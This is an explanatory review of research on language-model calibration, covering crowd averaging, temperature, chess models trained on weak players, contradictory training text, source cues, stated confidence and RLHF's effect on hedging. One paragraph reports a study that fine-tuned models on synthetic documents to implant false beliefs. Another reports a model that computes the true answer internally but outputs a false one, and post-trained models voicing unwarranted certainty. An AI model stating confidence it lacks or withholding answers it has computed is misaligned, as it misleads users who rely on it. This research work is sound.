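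For the second situation, the researchers used an experiment in which people judged whether a skeleton was a man's or a woman's from a number representing bone density. Everyone had the same training and saw the same numbers. Single estimates varied a lot, but averages of up to 20 people's estimates converged on perfect calibration. The averages became only a little more informative, because nobody knew anything the others didn't.

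Researchers have disagreed about whether the first result is an improvement. William Ferrell argued in 1994 that averaging doesn't improve calibration but only changes it systematically, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a decision on the numbers. Ariely and colleagues replied that averaging makes the outcomes much easier to predict, and that a suitable model can recalibrate the average afterwards. Ferrell's point is more relevant to the puzzle about language models, which is about calibration.

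#### Questions on which the crowd is wrong

The same 60-student comparison included a second set of questions, written by twelve volunteers who worked in pairs with an atlas and statistical tables and chose the countries themselves to make good general-knowledge questions. Of the statements that a single student rated above 50%, 65% were true. When the ratings of 60 students were averaged, the figure was just under 75%, and it had stopped rising by 30 students. The average was on the wrong side of 50% for about a quarter of the statements, and adding more similar students would not have changed that.

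Oddly, the average correlation between students was lower for these questions, at 0.30, so the correlation can't have captured what the students' errors had in common. Ariely and colleagues think that picking questions to test people's knowledge makes their errors coincide in some systematic way. They regard the random questions as closer to real life, where nobody is trying to trick people. They may be right, but people who build tests for language models also pick questions to test knowledge.

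Averaging helps less when judges' errors overlap. In simulations by Johnson, Budescu and Wallsten, with a correlation of 0.30 between judges, averaging 32 of them raised the share of statements whose estimated probability fell on the correct side of 50% from 73% to 93%. With a correlation of 0.60, the share rose only from 72% to 84%.

#### Pooling calibrated forecasts

Averaging calibrated forecasts necessarily makes the result underconfident. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Stephen Hora with a similar proof from 2004 for forecasts of quantities.

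For example, a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and two people each have a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. Each gives 80% when their clue favours the statement and 20% when it doesn't, so both are calibrated. If both clues favour it, the average is still 80%. The real probability is higher, because two independent clues agree:

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}\approx 94\%.$$

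The average treats the second clue as if it added nothing.

A short calculation shows that this always happens. If a forecast $p_i$ is calibrated, then $\mathbb E[y\,p_i]=\mathbb E[p_i^2]$. Let $\bar p$ be the plain average of several such forecasts and $D$ their average disagreement, measured as the variance in the example of the ten writers. Averaging over the forecasters gives

$$\mathbb E[y\,\bar p]=\mathbb E[\bar p^{\,2}]+D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E[(y-\bar p)\,\bar p]=D.$$

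If $\bar p$ were calibrated, the last expression would be zero. When $D$ is positive, events tend to happen more often than $\bar p$ predicts when $\bar p$ is high, and less often when it is low. So the disagreement that improves the Brier score also makes the average underconfident.

Ranjan and Gneiting conclude that such averages need recalibration, and propose averaging the forecasts and then adjusting the result with a fitted curve.

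Averaging the forecasts of overconfident people can reduce their overconfidence by moving the joint forecast closer to calibration. The size of this shift depends on how much they disagree, and it need not exactly offset their overconfidence. The average was calibrated in the skeleton study but not for the country questions.

The drift should also be weaker in a language model than in these experiments. A student who is 70% sure adds 0.7 to the average, but a writer who is 70% sure usually writes the answer without a hedge, which counts as a full vote. Vote shares are therefore more extreme than averages of the same people's probabilities.

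### Chess models trained on weak players

A model that averages many people might also be expected to give better answers than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, examined when this happens. They imagine $k$ experts, each of whom gives a response $y$ to a situation $x$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. If each training example comes from an expert picked at random, the model with the lowest log loss is the plain mixture:

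$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k f_i(y\mid x).$$

They prove that this model can't beat the best expert if it samples its responses at temperature 1. Sampling from the mixture is equivalent to picking an expert at random and copying what that expert would do, so the model's average reward equals the average of the experts' rewards, and the best expert does at least that well.

This is consistent with the example of the ten certain writers, where averaging halved the Brier score. If the model samples its answers to those questions, it is right 58% of the time, the same as the average writer, but its 70% confidence is a much better forecast than their 100%. The reward for the right move is averaged over the responses, so a mixture of experts gets only the experts' average reward. The Brier score and log loss measure the quality of the whole set of probabilities, which averaging improves.

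To give better answers, the model has to favour its most likely response, which it does at a low temperature. It then takes something close to a majority vote. Suppose two experts each know the answers to a different half of a test with four options per question and guess at random on the other half. Each is right 62.5% of the time. On every question, the mixture gives the correct answer

$$\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=62.5\%$$

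and each wrong answer 12.5%. Samples at temperature 1 are right 62.5% of the time, while the most likely answer is always right. As a forecast about its top answer, the mixture is underconfident by 37.5 points.

The researchers tested this by training models with 50 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess, which had published about a billion games from ten months of 2023. Each model's training data included only games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text consisted of the moves and the result, written out character by character. The models had no picture of the board or list of the rules, and they lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

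The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. At higher temperatures they lost this advantage over the players, as expected from the proof.

The improvement came from a few positions. Across 100 games by the model with the lowest cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and if different players blunder in different ways, the model gives no single blunder much probability.

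The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that occur more than a hundred times, they found that moves varied most among players rated under 1000 and least among those rated under 1500. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes.

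Three models are not much evidence for this. A small model that plays without the board position as input might be unable to get much beyond a rating of 1500, which would produce the same pattern. The effect of temperature has wider support, since language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters also did better on questions about Wikipedia passages at lower temperatures.

### What a lower temperature does to calibration

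Lowering the temperature helps a model choose, but it changes the probabilities too. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares each probability and rescales the results, so 70% and 30% become about 84% and 16%. For the questions on which ten writers split seven to three and the majority is right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Temperature | Probability of the majority answer | Sampled answers that are right | Brier score |
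| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 0.23 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The model's answers get better as the temperature falls, but its forecasts get worse. At temperatures near zero, it is as certain as the writers were but right more often.

A lower temperature raises confidence everywhere, so it improves calibration only where confidence was too low. If the majority were right on 95% of these questions, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the mixture's underconfidence from 25 points to about 11, but if they were right on 40%, it would increase the overconfidence from 30 points to about 44.

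A user can get both good answers and good calibration by taking the model's most likely answer and reading the model's confidence in it from the probabilities at temperature 1. Semantic confidence works this way.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the two can differ. The researchers invented a world of people, places and occupations and simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about it. Each expert held some true beliefs and some false ones, and the false ones were random substitutions, such as the wrong country for a person. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 on ten million of these paragraphs and had it complete statements about the world.

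With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the statements correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own, which means it gave the correct answer a probability of only about 20% on average. It was highly underconfident about its top answers because the experts' mistakes were spread over so many alternatives that 20% was enough to make the correct answer the most likely one.

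### Errors that many writers share

Real writers' mistakes aren't independent. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions. When most writers share a misconception, a majority vote picks it.

The mixture can still favour the truth if the people who know a subject write more about it. In a second experiment, the researchers divided the facts of their fictional world into 5,000 topics and gave each expert different levels of knowledge about them. A setting called $\alpha$ controlled how far the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who was right about a share $s$ of a topic's facts wrote down each of them with probability

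$$\alpha s+(1-\alpha).$$

At $\alpha=0$, experts write about everything equally. At $\alpha=1$, an expert who knows 10% of a topic writes down 10% of its facts, and an expert who knows all of it writes down all of them. With enough experts and a high $\alpha$, the model was highly accurate even when each expert knew only 10% of the facts overall, or 1% in some runs.

The proof about temperature 1 also doesn't apply here, because it assumes that all the experts write about everything equally often. If the two experts who each know half of a test wrote only about their own halves, the text would contain no wrong answers. A model could then be right every time without lowering the temperature, even though each expert would get only 62.5% of the whole test right.

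The model's calibration therefore depends on what people actually write, so those who write more about a topic have more influence. Suppose that chemists are right about some fact 90% of the time and other people 30% of the time. If each group writes half of the passages about it, 60% of the passages are right. If chemists write nine out of ten, 84% are right. Neither figure guarantees that the model is calibrated to the truth, but expert writers make it less likely that the model will favor a popular error.

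#### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, should be the worst case for a model that averages its writers, because many people give the same wrong answer to its questions and their errors don't cancel. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* lists it as a test on which base models could be miscalibrated under its theory. The theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text, and TruthfulQA's questions were chosen because common beliefs about them are wrong. The Apple researchers did not run the test.

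Kadavath and colleagues found their large base models well calibrated on questions about common myths. They also saw no tendency for larger models to do worse. We might expect such a tendency if predicting text better only meant repeating myths more faithfully.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different tasks. The theory is about answers that a model words for itself, whereas Kadavath and colleagues gave the model a lettered list of options to choose from. They stress that the list was crucial because, without it, a model has to divide its probability among different phrasings of the same answer.

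Listing the options probably also helps with myths. If a prompt asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks without listing answers, the familiar saying is an obvious continuation because the model has seen it many times. When the myth and the correct answer are both listed as lettered options, neither gains from being a stock phrase, because the model only has to predict a letter. In most texts that look like an exam, the letter after "Answer:" comes from someone who knew the answer or looked it up. The model would then be averaging over a better-informed group rather than everyone who repeats the saying. This explanation is a guess that fits the result. Researchers could test it by giving the same base model the same questions with and without the options and comparing its calibration.

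Good calibration on TruthfulQA doesn't mean that the models rejected the myths. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to the true answer and 40% to the myth on sixty questions, and the reverse on forty others. The answers it assigns 60% are right 60% of the time, and the answers it assigns 40% are right 40% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it prefers the myth on forty questions.

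## How the choice of texts and prompts affects calibration

A random sample of people polled about absinthe would include some who have never heard of it, but those people rarely write about it. Editors correct some of the mistakes of people who do, and quiz books print the right answer along with the question. The written answers that models train on may therefore be right much more often than the guesses people make in experiments. If so, a model calibrated to the text could come close to the truth even where people's errors don't cancel out.

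### Which answers reach the text

Suppose that 40 of 100 people know what absinthe is and the other 60 would guess, half of them correctly, so that 70 would be right in a quiz. If everyone who knows writes about absinthe, but only one guesser in ten does, the text contains 46 answers, of which 43 (93%) are right. On a set of questions like this, where the majority is always right, a model that matches the text would have 93% confidence in its top answer and be right every time, so it would be underconfident by 7 points. If everyone had written, its confidence would be 70%, and it would be underconfident by 30 points.

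People can only hold back if they realise they don't know. Suppose instead that 20 people know the truth, 40 firmly believe a myth, and 40 would guess. In a quiz, 40% would be right, including half the guessers, but if the guessers stayed silent, only 33% of the written answers would be right. By contrast, if the Konstanz students in Gigerenzer and colleagues' study had written down only the quiz answers they were certain of, 72% of the text would have been right, compared with 53% of all their answers.

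Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, and showed that a model can benefit from this kind of selection. Their simulation can't show how strongly real writers favor topics they know.

Editing should make text more accurate. An editor with a reference book can fix a wrong date, but probably won't fix a mistake that most educated people share. The remaining errors would be fewer and more uniform across texts, so a model that matched the text would be rightly confident on most questions and badly overconfident on a few. Editing also removes hesitation, for example by changing "1912, or was it 1913?" to "1913". This account is plausible but rests on reasoning, not on measurements of calibration.

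Answer keys have the most direct link to the truth. If the letter printed after a question is almost always the correct one, predicting that letter is the same task as predicting the correct answer, and log loss calibrates the model to both. The people who sat the exam could be overconfident without affecting this, because their answers aren't in the key. Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning on exam answers shows that keys can have this effect, but not how much of a base model's calibration comes from keys in its original training text.

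Developers also select texts, discarding pages that look worthless and repeating sources they think are good. This helps if better-written text tends to be more accurate. However, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, point out that existing filters are designed to catch things like spam and toxic language, not plausible statements that contradict established facts.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses invented biographies to show how much junk text can reduce the useful knowledge a model stores. One eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, each read about 100 times. The rest were junk, drawn from biographies of a pool of 100 million people, most of whom never appeared. Compared with training on the useful biographies alone, the useful knowledge stored per parameter fell by a factor of up to 20. After 1,000 readings of each useful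 biography, it was still lower by a factor of 1.3. When the junk repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, it did no harm.

The junk in this experiment was random rather than false, and the researchers measured knowledge, not calibration. A model that knows less can still be calibrated if its probabilities are correspondingly lower. Filtering therefore has a clearer benefit for accuracy than for calibration.

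### Training on contradictory answers

Training text still contains many contradictions after selection. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Nothing marked which solution was correct, so a model that matched the text exactly would give each solution a probability of 50%.

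Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one. This can be misleading. If the model gives the correct solution 50% and spreads the other 50% over ten possible errors, the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could have produced:

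$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model with 86 million parameters gave correct solutions a 59% share when the errors were random. In the usual comparison, the correct solution won 87% of the time, which greatly exaggerates the effect. When all the wrong solutions followed the same false rule, the correct share was 49%, so the model showed no preference. When 80% of the solutions followed that rule, the model favoured it in 90% of comparisons.

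This is probably because a model can work out both the correct answer and a consistently wrong one from the problem itself, but can't predict a random error. Results from larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, gave some support to this explanation. The correct share was about 55% when the choice of error was random and about 44% when it depended on a digit in the problem, which a model could learn to use. Krestnikov couldn't tell whether the lower share came from a shift towards the false answers or from less confidence in the correct one.

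Scattered errors seem to have two disadvantages. They split their share of the probability, as in a majority vote, and their total share may also be smaller than their frequency in the text. The second effect is modest and less certain. It didn't appear in models below 86 million parameters on the main set of problems, and in one further experiment a consistent false rule was also at a slight disadvantage. Krestnikov has also withdrawn three claims from an earlier version of the paper after better controls contradicted them.

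Churina and colleagues continued training four pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 ordinary facts. Some passages gave a plausible false version, such as naming the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal. The passages imitated news, forums, academic writing and other styles, but the style didn't indicate which version was true.

| Share of passages with the false version | Share of the model's answers that gave the false version |
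| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and up to about 64% |

Typically, another 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version. So when half of the passages were false, the false version made up roughly a third to a half of the answers that matched either version. This is roughly what we would expect from a model that follows the text but keeps some influence from its earlier training. The researchers conclude that false knowledge replaced true knowledge instead of creating uncertainty, because the number of unclear answers hardly changed. But that number is a poor measure of uncertainty because it also includes badly formatted answers, and the study didn't measure calibration.

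### Learning which sources to rely on

Outside such experiments, text usually contains hints about its source, such as a web address or writing style. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model learns to use these hints when it reads something new.

They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about famous people, with their names replaced by made-up ones. Separate passages explained the names, for example that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each explanation began with one of two random strings, which served as source labels. Explanations with one label always agreed with the questions and answers about the same person, and those with the other label always contradicted them.

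In a second stage, the model trained only on explanations of new names, with the same two labels. It then answered questions about the new people better when their explanations had the reliable label. Nothing in the second stage showed which explanations were right, so the model must have learned in the first stage to rely more on explanations with that label.

The effect was small but appeared consistently over 20 runs. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. When the labels were accurate only 95% of the time in the first stage, the model relied more on the label than on whether an explanation fitted the answers it had seen, so it absorbed wrong explanations labelled reliable more than right ones labelled unreliable. A model that learns to rely on good sources may therefore also absorb their occasional mistakes and be confident in them.

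However, when the researchers asked the model directly who a made-up name stood for, it did better if the explanation had a label it had never seen before than if it had the reliable label. They couldn't explain this, but the model may have mainly learned to disregard the unreliable label. They also note that they used only toy data.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that source labels had a larger effect on how much a model stores. When they put a special token at the start of every useful biography, junk text in the training data reduced stored knowledge by a factor of 2 instead of 20. When the models read each biography 300 times, the loss disappeared. They compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org. The models learned from the training data alone that the token marked text worth storing.

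Labelling a text as false can do little to stop a model from learning to believe it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on false documents that began with a warning that they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models recognised the warning when asked about it, but training on the documents could still strengthen the false beliefs. The warning weakened this effect for egregious falsehoods and made no difference for plausible ones. A model can apparently identify an unreliable source without giving it less weight in training.

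Hints can also apply to groups of writers. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style, and that a model learns to treat them as one type, called a persona. They tested this with artificial arithmetic in which every operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Truthful writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20%. A token at the start of each equation identified the writer.

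For some writers, the training text left out all equations with one operator. If the other writers fell into clear truthful and untruthful groups, the model predicted true answers on the missing operator for the truthful writer and false ones for the untruthful writer. If the other writers were each right about different operators, the model predicted false answers even for the most truthful writer, because the writer most similar to that one used the false meaning of the missing operator.

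The same researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, a post-trained model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. This raised the share of truthful answers on other questions from the test from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia brought no improvement. The training questions had no factual connection to the test questions, so Alpaca can't have just learned the answers. But it could have learned a shortcut, because many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often correct. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers made little difference (54% to 59%), while training on false ones lowered the score to 31%.

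### Calibration on several kinds of text at once

The argument from log loss so far allows a model to be underconfident about history and overconfident about chemistry, because the imaginary editor sees only the model's probabilities. Suppose half the questions are about history and half about chemistry, and the model assigns 80% probability to each of its answers but is right 90% of the time in history and 70% in chemistry. An editor who also sees the subject can change 80% to 90% for history and to 70% for chemistry, which lowers the log loss by about 0.03 nats per question.

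*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses this idea to explain how one model can be calibrated on several tests at once, which is called multicalibration. The paper sketches a version of its theorem in which the edits may depend on the kind of text a question belongs to. A model should then be calibrated on each kind if it can foresee its own answers and can easily tell the kinds apart. The researchers think their models could easily tell mathematics problems from trivia, but they didn't test this separately.

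Strictly, the theory applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training text. A base model is trained on much more than school mathematics, for example, so a mathematics test doesn't meet this condition. But the researchers suggest that the training text is so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had been trained on questions like those in each test. For this to work, the prompt's style must also resemble some of the training text, and that kind of text must make up a reasonable share of the whole.

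### When a cue marks people who are wrong

If a model is calibrated to each kind of text separately, it is also calibrated to the kinds that are mostly wrong. Suppose that on every question in a two-option test, 70% of all writers are right, but only 20% are right in a group marked by some cue, such as the name of a website. The table compares two models that continue text from this group.

| Model | Average log loss | Probability of the true answer | Probability of the top answer | Top answer is right | Calibration to the truth |
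| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the cue | 1.03 | 70% | 70% | Always | Underconfident by 30 points |
| Uses the cue | 0.50 | 20% | 80% | Never | Overconfident by 80 points |

Training favours the model that uses the cue, because using it halves the log loss on the group's text. That model imitates the text better and is perfectly calibrated to it, but is far worse calibrated to the truth. It may still have the information to give the right answer, since without the cue it would favour the truth. If the group writes a tenth of the text, the other writers are right 76% of the time, and the model would give the true answer a probability of 76% when the cue is missing.

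A cue that marks textbook authors who are right 98% of the time has the opposite effect, since the model would assign the true answer a probability of 98%. Whether better imitation improves calibration to the truth depends on which writers the cue marks.

None of these studies made exactly this comparison, but the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues comes close. Their model gave false answers for an untruthful writer even on an operator it had never seen that writer use. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal state. For every writer, the classifiers recovered the true answer in at least 92% of cases, compared with less than 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. So the model had apparently computed the true answer and still produced the false one. The experiment didn't measure calibration, and it made imitation easier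 by naming the writer in every equation.

Research that Joshi and colleagues cite gives some indirect evidence from real models. On questions about common misconceptions, larger models were at first less truthful than smaller ones, which is what we would expect if they had become better at imitating mistaken writers. Later work found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size.

### How a prompt points to a kind of writer

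When a researcher tests a base model, the prompt is the only clue to what kind of text the model is continuing. If an exam layout helps the model answer questions about common myths because it suggests the writer knew the answer, it may improve calibration on other questions for the same reason.

Solved examples could strengthen the clue. Suppose that half of all quiz-like texts come from careful writers, who are right 95% of the time, and half from careless ones, who are right 50% of the time. Before seeing any answers, a model should expect the next one to be right 72.5% of the time. After five correct answers, the odds that the writer is careful are

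$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.5}\right)^5\approx 25\text{ to }1,$$

and the next answer should be right about 93% of the time. The model can only make this inference if it can tell that the five answers are correct.

The same improvements have simpler explanations. Letters keep a model from dividing its probability among different wordings, and examples show it the format. Joshi and colleagues have some evidence that examples do more. Putting 20 truthful answers in the prompt made Alpaca substantially more truthful on unrelated questions, although 10 did not. But Alpaca is a post-trained model, and they measured truthfulness, not calibration. A direct test would give a base model examples in the same format but with wrong letters. The model's confidence in the correct option should stay the same if examples only teach the format, and fall if they indicate what kind of writer produced the text.

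The format of exam questions can also mislead a model. Kadavath and colleagues' models may have given "none of the above" too little probability because this option is rarely correct in real exams. The low probability would fit exam text but not the altered test, where the option was correct more often. However, showing the models solved examples from the altered test didn't correct the error, which is evidence against this explanation.

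Examples in the prompt can also be ambiguous. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used examples that were obviously true or false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested the model on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The model could sort the examples equally well by whether they were true or by whether they sounded true, and it switched back and forth between these two rules as pretraining went on. Examples from the same test as the question should reduce this problem if they include some surprising answers.

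Models don't always use a prompt's hints about reliability, even when the hints are good. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), which presents models with contradictory sources, no model consistently followed the trustworthy one. Llama models tended to follow whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often followed the last.

A prompt that asks for expert text may make a model overconfident. The forum post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* argues this with the example of a physics professor who calls a method the state of the art. The claim is probably true, and a reader can expect the rest of the professor's text to agree with it. Models see many such texts in training and learn to treat earlier statements as evidence for what follows. When a model writes as an expert, it also treats its own inventions as evidence, and it rarely corrects itself because experts rarely do so in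 print. The post reports no experiment. Its argument applies to long answers but not to a single-letter answer, because the model has not yet written anything it could treat as evidence.

### Changing only the writers' confidence

None of these experiments varied how well calibrated the writers were while keeping the rest of the text the same. Krestnikov, Churina and colleagues, and Joshi and colleagues all changed how often the text was right or what kind of errors it contained. To test whether overconfidence passes from writers to models, a researcher would need two groups of simulated writers who give the same answers with different degrees of confidence.

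If these writers state only their answers, the two groups produce identical texts, so models trained on them can differ only by chance. The writers' confidence can affect the model only if it changes what they write, for example because confident people write more often or use stronger words. A researcher could add these differences to the simulated text one at a time and see which make the model overconfident.

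## Confidence that the model states in words and numbers

People sometimes write down how sure they are, and a base model learns to predict these statements like any other text. Training only teaches it to write "90% sure" as often as people do in similar passages. The argument that a model will copy human miscalibration should therefore be strongest for stated confidence.

Suppose that people answering some kind of quiz question write "90% sure" after four answers in five and "70% sure" after the rest, and that they are right 70% of the time whichever number they write. A model that gives the two numbers the same frequencies has an average log loss of

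$$-0.8\ln 0.8-0.2\ln 0.2\approx 0.50$$

nats per number. A model that wrote the more accurate "70%" four times in five would have a loss of

$$-0.8\ln 0.2-0.2\ln 0.8\approx 1.33.$$

Training therefore pushes the model away from the accurate number.

The imitator's average stated confidence is 86%, regardless of its own accuracy. It is overconfident by 16 points if it is right 70% of the time, as the writers are, and by 46 points if it is right 40% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, it is underconfident by 9 points. The training loss never compares the stated number with the accuracy of the model's own answers, because in the training text the number follows an answer that a person gave.

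Copying people's stated confidence would go wrong even if the writers were perfectly calibrated, because the model is good at different things than they are. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans point out that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. If it copied people's confidence, it would be too cautious about security and too sure about arithmetic.

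The loss creates a weak link between the confidence a model states and whether its answer is right. If people are right more often when they write "90%" than when they write "60%", a model can predict the number better by working out which answers are likely to be right. Its numbers could then be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but still too high overall.

### Signs that models copy people's habits

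The confidence ratings that chatbots give look much like the ones people give. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models to answer eight sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics, and to rate their confidence in each answer. Most of the ratings were between 80% and 100%, and they were usually multiples of 5.

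| Model | Average calibration error | Chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 52 points | 51% |
| Vicuna (13B) | 46 points | 53% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 44 points | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38 points | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 18 points | 63% |

The last column would be 50% if the confidence contained no information about which answers were right. Most of the models were close to 50%.

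Higher accuracy alone reduces the calibration error of an overconfident model, so GPT-4's lower error doesn't show that it was much better at judging its answers. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 was right 93.6% of the time when it reasoned step by step, and it gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its calibration error was only 6.4 points, but its confidence scores could not help anyone find the wrong answers.

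The models often contained better information about which answers were right than their stated confidence showed. Xiong and colleagues sampled five answers from GPT-3.5 to each mathematics problem and used the agreement among them as the confidence. Right answers then had higher confidence than wrong ones 93% of the time, compared with 55% when the model stated its confidence as a number.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, looked for the source of such habits in the Pile, a popular collection of training text. Percentages in the Pile are often multiples of 5 or 10, with large peaks at 50%, 95% and 100%. This fits the rounding in the models' answers, but it is weaker evidence about overconfidence because the counts include phrases such as "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval".

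People rarely used "100%" to say they were certain. In a sample of 100 passages that excluded computer code, 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and three claimed complete certainty. The researchers also counted phrases in the part of the Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Per million words, "I'm sure" and "it must be" appeared 280 times in questions and 104 times in answers, while "it could be" and "maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those who answered often hedged out of politeness.

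If models learn these associations, a confident phrase might lead to worse answers. To test this, the researchers put 50 phrases after trivia questions and let GPT-3 complete the sentence. It was right 47% of the time after hedges and 40% of the time after phrases of certainty. On one set of questions, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Verbs that presuppose that a statement is true, such as "realize", caused most of the difference. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on TriviaQA, one of the question sets, but the gap was only about 3 points.

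Numbers were no better a guide to accuracy. GPT-3 gave the right answer 57% of the time on 50 trivia questions when the answer followed "I'm 90% sure it's". Accuracy usually peaked when the phrase contained a number between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%.

This experiment doesn't show how a model chooses a phrase, because the researchers chose the phrases and measured how each one affected the answer. The explanation from Stack Exchange is also indirect, since people there mostly ask for help with problems and don't answer trivia. But the results show that GPT-3 didn't treat "90% sure" as a statement about its own accuracy.

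#### Habits in different languages

Comparing languages gives some of the clearest evidence of copying. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge a lot, while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three post-trained models the same 7,494 exam questions in five languages and asked for an expression of confidence with each answer.

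GPT-4o followed the habits of each language's speakers when it expressed confidence. In Japanese, 59% of the expressions it used to convey its confidence were hedges. Strong expressions made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Accuracy doesn't explain the stronger wording in Mandarin, because GPT-4o was right 76% of the time in Mandarin and 81% in English. As a result, 18% of its strongly worded answers in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11% in English.

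Part of the difference could come from the prompts. Each prompt included ten example answers with expressions that speakers of the language had supplied, and a typical hedge may be stronger in one language than in another. The amount of hedging is also an imperfect measure of confidence, since the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) proposes a more direct approach, which traces a model's stated confidence back to particular training passages. It compares how the model would change if trained on a passage with how it would change if trained on its own answer and stated confidence. The more similar the two changes, the more influence the method attributes to the passage. The method separates passages about the subject of the question from passages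 that contain expressions of confidence. More influence from the passages with expressions of confidence would suggest that the model had copied a way of speaking instead of drawing on what it had learned about the subject.

### How post-training discourages hedging

If people hedge so often when they answer questions, base models should hedge too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models to express their certainty while answering exam questions. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and so did a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on example answers. Versions trained with RLHF, which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer, used more expressions of certainty than hedges.

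The nine post-trained models in the main experiment said how confident they were in only about 5% of their answers when they weren't asked to. When they expressed certainty, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% when they hedged. Their wording was therefore some indication of accuracy, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

A model also conveys confidence when it leaves out a hedge. Researchers showed 25 people only the beginning of an answer to a difficult geography question and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when its beginning expressed certainty, and about as often when it was a plain statement.

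To find out why RLHF had this effect, the researchers tested a reward model, the part of RLHF that scores answers. They gave it questions followed only by an opening phrase such as "I think it's". On average, plain openings scored 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study by Leng and others also found that reward models tend to favour confident responses.

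The reward model had learned from datasets in which annotators chose the better of two texts. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also less common in the chosen texts (2.72%) than in the rejected ones (2.95%). The annotators seem to have preferred plain statements, which readers treat as confident anyway.

This bias is small, but RLHF can make it much larger through the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues described, in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do.

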